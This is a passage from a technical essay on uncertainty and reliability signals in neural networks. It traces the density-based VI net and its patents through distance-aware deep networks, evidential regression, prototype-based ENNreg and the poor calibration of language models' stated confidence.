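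A patent with the same design, *Method and apparatus for operating neural network with missing and/or incomplete data*, describes a system that changes or withholds the predicted output when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The design is meant for incomplete plant data, and its preprocessing stage passes on its own uncertainty. A failed sensor can therefore make a prediction less reliable even if the plant is in a familiar condition.

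These patents had some commercial importance. Google Patents lists Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial control equipment, as the current owner of Pavilion Technologies' *Method for operating a neural network with missing and/or incomplete data* and records litigation over the patent family. But this doesn't show that operators used the validity model, because a patent describes a design its owner wants to protect, and a lawsuit may concern any part of that design.

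Pavilion, Aspen Technology and Siemens hold later patents that cite the VI net patent. These citations are also weak evidence, since they show only that an applicant or examiner considered the earlier design relevant. Google Patents lists the VI net patent as expired for unpaid fees, which does not suggest that it was licensed profitably.

According to Paven, networks in live applications more often served as the plant model inside a conventional control scheme than as controllers themselves. Kramer and colleagues designed their reactor network for this role, so its intended use was realistic. But the networks in use may not have had reliability outputs. The sleep-disorder system, for example, reached the market without them.

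The strongest evidence for reliability signals in industry comes from tests on recorded data, such as the data from the condenser and the paper mill. Neither the theses nor the patents document a plant where engineers routinely used a density warning and counted its false alarms and the faults it caught and missed.

### What should happen after a warning

When a doubtful prediction is withheld, the controller lacks the model it needs, so the engineer must provide a fallback. The controller could hold its last setting, hand over to a simpler controller or an operator, or shut the plant down.

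The simulated reactor shows why this choice is difficult. Holding the feed temperature at minute 22 would stop the drift if the controller caused it, but might do nothing if the cause was something else, such as a failing heater. A simple controller tuned at 400 K would also be a poor fallback, because its tuning would be based on a warmer feed always giving more product, and it would make the same mistake as the network above 434 K. Cooling the feed would return the reactor to familiar conditions, but the engineer has to work that out from knowledge of the reactor, because the density is a single number and doesn't indicate a direction.

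A signal that hovers around its threshold can also make a controller switch repeatedly between the network and the fallback. In the drift test, Max-Act stayed at about 0.5 for eight minutes, and a controller that relied on it might have switched every few readings. Engineers usually prevent this by setting two thresholds. For example, the controller could switch to the fallback when Max-Act falls below 0.5 and return to the network only when Max-Act rises above 0.6.

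Frequent readings also turn a small error rate into many false alarms. With 114 training examples, the VI net's density threshold should wrongly reject about one familiar input in 115, which means about 25 false alarms a day if there is a reading every 30 seconds. The condenser's density threshold rejects 2% of the training inputs, so in similar conditions the detector would be unavailable for about 29 minutes a day. If the condenser's residuals were normally distributed with the estimated standard deviation, about 65 of its 1,440 daily readings would exceed the limit by chance.

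A common remedy is to wait for several large residuals in a row. If successive readings were independent, three in a row would occur by chance only about once a week. Real residuals tend to stay high or low for several minutes, so the true rate would be higher. Even at one false alarm a week, a condenser that develops one fault a year would produce about 52 false alarms for each real one, and operators might stop responding to alarms. Waiting three minutes does little harm when a condenser fault develops slowly. In the reactor, waiting for three readings would let the controller make several more corrections in the wrong direction.

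The right threshold therefore depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose an unnecessary switch to the fallback costs $1,000 in lost product, and a wrong correction, which the fallback would prevent, costs $50,000. Switching then saves money on average when the probability of a wrong correction exceeds 2%. Neither the density nor Max-Act is that probability, so the engineer must estimate from past data how often the model fails at each level of the signal. For classifiers, whose outputs approximate probabilities, Fischer leaves the threshold for rejecting a case to a human expert, who can change it without retraining the network.

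A cautious rule can produce many needless warnings even when the error bounds are correct. In the reactor with a limit of 450 K, a prediction of 445 K with a standard deviation of 4 K triggers a warning because its bound reaches 453 K, but the true temperature exceeds the limit in only 11% of such cases. Paven points out that the calculation for undetected failures can also give the rate of false detections, so an engineer can compare the two rates before choosing the width of the bound.

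In the condenser system, no alarm can mean either that the condenser is healthy or that the detector has no basis for a judgement. The display needs to show the operator which applies, because in the second case someone has to check the condenser by other means.

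## Do these methods work with many inputs and in deep networks?

Most of the tests so far used few inputs: one for the sine-shaped function, two for the condenser, eight for paper curl and 13 for the reactor. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Comparing a new input with the training data becomes harder as the number of inputs N grows. This growth directly worsens the VI net's density estimate, because the formula divides by a unit's volume, which is proportional to the unit's width to the power N.

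### Density in many dimensions

With N inputs, a width that is 10% too large makes the volume too large by a factor of 1.1ᴺ, which is about 1.2 for 2 inputs, 3.5 for 13 and 14,000 for 100. The errors differ from unit to unit, because the widths come from the distances between centres and k-means places the centres somewhat arbitrarily. An error shared by all units would do little harm, because the network divides every density by the largest one.

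A wider unit also has a larger effective count, which offsets part of the error. If the data filled all N directions evenly, the count would grow as fast as the volume and the density would hardly change, but plant data rarely do this because many sensors move together. Suppose 13 inputs vary in only three independent directions. A unit that is 10% wider then has about 1.3 times the count (1.1³) but 3.5 times the volume (1.1¹³), so its density is about 2.6 times too low. Since the extrapolation threshold is the lowest density at any training input, one such unit can lower the threshold for the whole network.

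Data also run short when there are many inputs. Dividing each of 13 inputs into a low half and a high half gives 8,192 combinations, and the reactor's 114 examples can cover at most 1.4% of them. The shortage also affects error bounds, for which Ohn proved a rate for intervals that are right at every input. At that rate, halving the coverage error with 13 inputs takes about 33,000 times as many examples in the least smooth case.

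Distance becomes less informative as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random points averages 1.8 for 2 inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.9. For 100 inputs, it averages 14.1, but the standard deviation is still about 1. Out of 1,000 training examples with 100 inputs each, the nearest to a typical new input is about 11 away and the farthest about 17.

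With many inputs, a single faulty sensor is easy to miss. A reading wrong by five standard deviations adds 25 to the squared distance from a typical training example. With 2 inputs, the squared distance rises from 4 to 29, so the distance nearly triples. With 100 inputs, the squared distance rises from 200 to 225, so the distance grows only from 14.1 to 15.0, which is within its ordinary variation.

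Max-Act can fail in the opposite way, by rejecting familiar inputs. When data are sparse, many centres lie on a single training example, and a new input from the same conditions is about as far from the nearest centre as the centres are from each other. That distance is roughly one width, so Max-Act is about 0.37, below the threshold of 0.5. The reactor network avoided this, probably because its successive readings were strongly related and its inputs varied in far fewer than 13 independent directions.

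### Repairing the VI net

Rodrigues Neto, Roisenberg and Schwedersky Neto built directly on the 1992 design. They removed restrictions in its density calculation and improved its coverage on unevenly dense data. In 2010 they extended this work to sparse data with many inputs.

Their 2009 paper cites Terrell and Scott's 1992 work on kernel density estimates whose width varies by location. Terrell and Scott found that estimates based on nearest neighbours perform poorly with one or two variables but begin to be useful with three or more. This supports adapting the widths when there are many inputs, but doing so doesn't supply the missing data. Improving coverage where density varies also doesn't ensure reliable coverage in 100 dimensions.

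The group continued to focus mainly on uneven data. Rodrigues Neto, das Neves and Roisenberg (2013), in *Comparative study on local and global strategies for confidence estimation*, compared local and global ways of calculating prediction intervals. They also proposed new methods of both kinds for sigmoid and RBF networks, designed for data in which both the density and the variance of the residuals change, and tested them on simulated and real problems. The oil company Petrobras partly funded the work through a project on describing underground reservoirs. Such intervals are well suited to this use because wells are expensive and their locations are far from random.

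Estimating an error from similar earlier cases is still competitive in some applications. Researchers forecasting patients' vital signs compared two such methods on large public data sets. The first took the errors of the most similar validation examples as the likely errors of a new forecast. It did best on readings taken every minute, perhaps because frequent readings supply more similar cases. The second assumed a particular joint distribution of errors and uncertainty estimates. It did better on hourly readings and consistently beat conformal prediction.

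### Measuring distance in learned features

In images, distance between raw inputs is a poor guide to similarity, even with unlimited data. Suppose a black image contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 28 pixels tall. Moving the line one pixel to the side changes 56 pixels, a distance of √56 ≈ 7.5. Deleting the line changes only 28 pixels, a distance of √28 ≈ 5.3. The image with no line therefore counts as more similar to the original than the image with the line slightly moved.

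A deep network passes its inputs through many layers. The values in its last hidden layer, called features, usually describe an image much better than the pixels do, and there are fewer features than pixels. One could therefore apply Max-Act or a density estimate to the features. But training preserves only what helps to predict the output, so an unfamiliar input can have the same features as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse.

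The plant whose operators always raise the pressure with the temperature is a small example. Suppose both inputs are scaled from 0 to 1 and the network has learned a single feature, u = T + P. In the training data T and P are equal, so u takes every value from 0 to 2. A hot reactor at low pressure, with T = 1 and P = 0, has u = 1, the same as the routine condition T = P = 0.5. The two conditions are 0.71 apart in the original inputs, but no density estimate based on u can distinguish them, however accurate it is.

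Reducing the number of inputs beforehand carries the same risk. In this plant, projecting the data onto the direction in which they vary most would also keep T + P and discard T − P. Reconstructing the original inputs from the feature reveals the loss. For u = 1, the best guess is T = P = 0.5, which gives an error of 0.71. Pomerleau used this kind of check in his driving networks in 1992.

### Networks that are aware of distance

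A second problem is that the output layer of an ordinary classifier can assign a probability near 1 to an input far from any training data. This layer converts a score for each class into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If an input lies five times as far out in the same direction, the difference is 10 and the probability is 0.99995.

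In 2020, Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced this layer with an RBF layer in a method called deterministic uncertainty quantification. Each class has a centre in a space of learned features, and the network assigns an input to the class whose centre responds most strongly. If even that response is weak, this indicates that the input is unfamiliar. This measure is Max-Act with one unit per class, calculated from learned features instead of raw inputs. The resemblance doesn't establish that the method came from the VI net, because RBF networks had many other users.

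Van Amersfoort and colleagues added a penalty to counter feature collapse, which applies when the output responds too much or too little to small changes in the input. They reported that a single network matched or outperformed an ensemble at recognising images from a different data set, such as telling house numbers from the animals and vehicles it was trained on.

The penalty constrains the overall size of the response, but it doesn't ensure a response in every direction. For example, the feature T + P responds to changes in temperature and in pressure, so it can satisfy such a penalty, but it doesn't change when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. The penalty also acts only at the training inputs, so nothing enforces it in the regions where unfamiliar inputs lie.

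Jeremiah Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter constraint the same year. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so its output is h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times as much as its input, with c below 1, the layer multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Two different inputs therefore cannot produce the same features. An output layer based on Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, uses these distances to estimate uncertainty.

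The guarantee weakens with depth because the factors multiply. With c = 0.1 and ten layers, a distance can shrink to 0.35 times its original size or grow to 2.6 times. With c = 0.5, it can shrink to 0.001 times or grow to 58 times. The guarantee does not hold if any layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

Preserving distance also brings back some of the original difficulty. If the features preserved pixel distances exactly, the displaced line would again be farther from the original than the empty image is. But a network that ignored every pixel change that doesn't affect the class could give unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones. Designers want features between these extremes, and which differences the network should ignore depends on the task.

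Replacing the output layer alone therefore isn't enough. *Iterpretable Learning with Distance Aware Radial Basis Function Networks* (2024), a paper from the company Lone Star, reports high-quality uncertainty estimates after replacing a classifier's softmax layer with RBF units. These units can detect that features lie far from all the centres, but they cannot recover a difference that earlier layers have removed. In 2022, Janis Postels and colleagues compared several distance-aware methods on realistic vision tasks. The methods detected unfamiliar inputs well, but when the data shifted, their uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match how often the network was wrong.

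### Learning how much evidence there is

Alexander Amini and colleagues took another route in 2020 with deep evidential regression. It extends the learned variance of Nix and Weigend so that one network also estimates its model uncertainty, without an ensemble. The network has four outputs: the prediction γ and three positive numbers ν, α and β. From these it calculates

- noise variance = β/(α − 1)
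- model variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

The model variance is the noise variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of measurements. So ν corresponds to the VI net's effective count, but here the network learns ν by minimising a loss, whereas the VI net calculates its count from training examples near the unit.

The loss has two parts. The first decreases as the outputs make the training measurements more probable. The second is a penalty proportional to |y − γ|(2ν + α), where y is the measured value, so high evidence increases the loss most where the error is large. Amini and colleagues reported well-calibrated estimates on several benchmarks, including estimating distances in photographs.

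Nis Meinert and colleagues identified a basic flaw in 2022. The probability of a measurement depends on γ, on α and on the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, but not on β and ν separately. With α = 3, these three settings make every possible measurement exactly equally probable:

| ν | β | Noise variance | Model variance | Total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
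| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

No amount of data can distinguish the rows on this criterion. The penalty does distinguish them, and it always favours a smaller ν. The split between noise and doubt therefore depends on the penalty and the course of training rather than the number of examples. An engineer who used the split to choose between a better instrument and more experiments could easily choose wrongly. Meinert and colleagues concluded that the method is a heuristic, not an exact way to quantify uncertainty.

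A related objection applies to evidential classifiers. Suppose 70% of the examples with a certain reading come from fault A. One network outputs a probability of exactly 0.7, and another outputs a range from 0.5 to 0.9. Both give the next example a 70% chance of coming from fault A, so the outcomes can't show which network expresses the right amount of uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2023 that no loss calculated from such outcomes alone properly rewards a network for reporting its uncertainty about the probability itself.

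The case for the method is mainly empirical. Meinert and colleagues called its effectiveness "unreasonable" because it often worked in spite of the theory. An early evidential classifier by Sensoy and colleagues, trained on handwritten digits, was far less certain about letters than ordinary networks or ensembles were, and it still classified digits with normal accuracy. This result is ambiguous, since a letter O does look more like a 0 than a 7, and complete uncertainty about it would be wrong. To fix a problem in training, Ye and colleagues added a term to the loss in 2024, because the original network can almost stop learning from examples to which it has assigned very high uncertainty.

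In the same year, Maohao Shen and colleagues showed that the uncertainty learned by evidential classifiers can persist even with unlimited data, although model uncertainty should vanish. They suggested using these classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs. This use is easier to defend because ranking inputs by unfamiliarity doesn't require an accurate uncertainty estimate for each one.

### Evidence from prototypes

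An evidential network can also build distance into its structure. Denœux, in *Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets*, describes a network called ENNreg that places prototypes among the inputs. The similarity between an input x and prototype k is

sₖ(x) = exp(−γₖ²‖x − wₖ‖²),

where wₖ is the position of the prototype and γₖ is a scale. This is the activation of an RBF unit with a width of 1/γₖ. Denœux derives the network from his own earlier classifiers, which combined evidence from neighbours and prototypes, so the similarity to the VI net is again a resemblance.

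Each prototype has its own linear prediction μₖ(x), noise variance σₖ² and precision hₖ. The precision expresses how strongly the prototype's evidence restricts the answer. With the weights gₖ = sₖ(x)hₖ, the three outputs of the network are

- prediction: μ(x) = Σgₖμₖ(x) / Σgₖ
- noise variance: σ²(x) = Σgₖ²σₖ² / (Σgₖ)²
- precision: h(x) = Σgₖ

The first two formulas divide by the sum of the weights, but the third doesn't. As a result, far from every prototype, the noise variance levels off like the VI net's error bound, and the precision falls to zero like the VI net's density.

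For example, place two prototypes at 0 and 2 with widths of 1, as in the two-unit VI net. Let them predict constant values of 3 and 5, with noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 and precisions of 20 and 5. ENNreg can turn the precision into a belief interval, a range that the evidence supports to a stated degree. If one ignores the noise, the half-width at a degree of 95% is √(6.0/h):

| Input x | Prediction | Noise standard deviation | Precision h | Half-width from precision alone |
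| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 49 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 0.28 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 8.1 |

At x = −3, the VI net's bound was only 0.21, and the user had to check the density to find out that the bound was meaningless. Here, the lack of evidence widens the interval itself. But the precision is higher at x = 1, in the gap between the prototypes, than at x = 2, where one of them lies. The VI net's density had the same weakness.

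Denœux trains the whole network with a loss that combines two measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the degree to which the evidence supports a small interval around the measured value, and plausibility is the degree to which the evidence doesn't rule that interval out. Rewarding only belief would always favour infinite precision, while rewarding only plausibility would favour zero precision, because an answer that excludes nothing is always plausible. The designer therefore sets a weight λ between the two, with a smaller λ giving more cautious predictions. λ influences the intervals much as a prior does in a Bayesian network.

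The intervals still have to be calibrated, which for Denœux means that a 95% belief interval contains at least 95% of measurements. This definition allows intervals that are too wide. He shows how to calibrate the intervals by adjusting the precision. In his experiments, ENNreg was competitive with random forests (averages of many decision trees) and Monte Carlo dropout in both accuracy and calibration.

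Precision is guaranteed to fall with distance from the prototypes, but these may not lie near the training data. The VI net placed its centres by running k-means on the training inputs alone. ENNreg moves its prototypes during training to reduce the loss, so one could settle where there are few examples. Researchers have also added evidential layers of this type to deep classifiers. These layers measure distances between features, so an unfamiliar input will get high precision if the network maps it to the same features as a familiar one.

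### Confidence stated in words

Large language models can state a confidence with each answer, but this is more text from the same model and isn't based on a count of similar examples. The VI net's density and bounds follow from a fixed formula applied to identifiable training examples, so an engineer can trace a wide bound to the residuals that caused it. A language model's stated confidence also differs from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. OpenAI reported in 2023 that these probabilities closely matched the accuracy of GPT-4's answers to test questions before the model's final training as an assistant, and matched it less closely afterwards. Phan and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions, and asked for a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. Most of the models answered fewer than one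 question in ten correctly, and the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because its creators kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and those models are now old. But the models had no reliable way to signal that these questions were harder than the ones they usually answered correctly.
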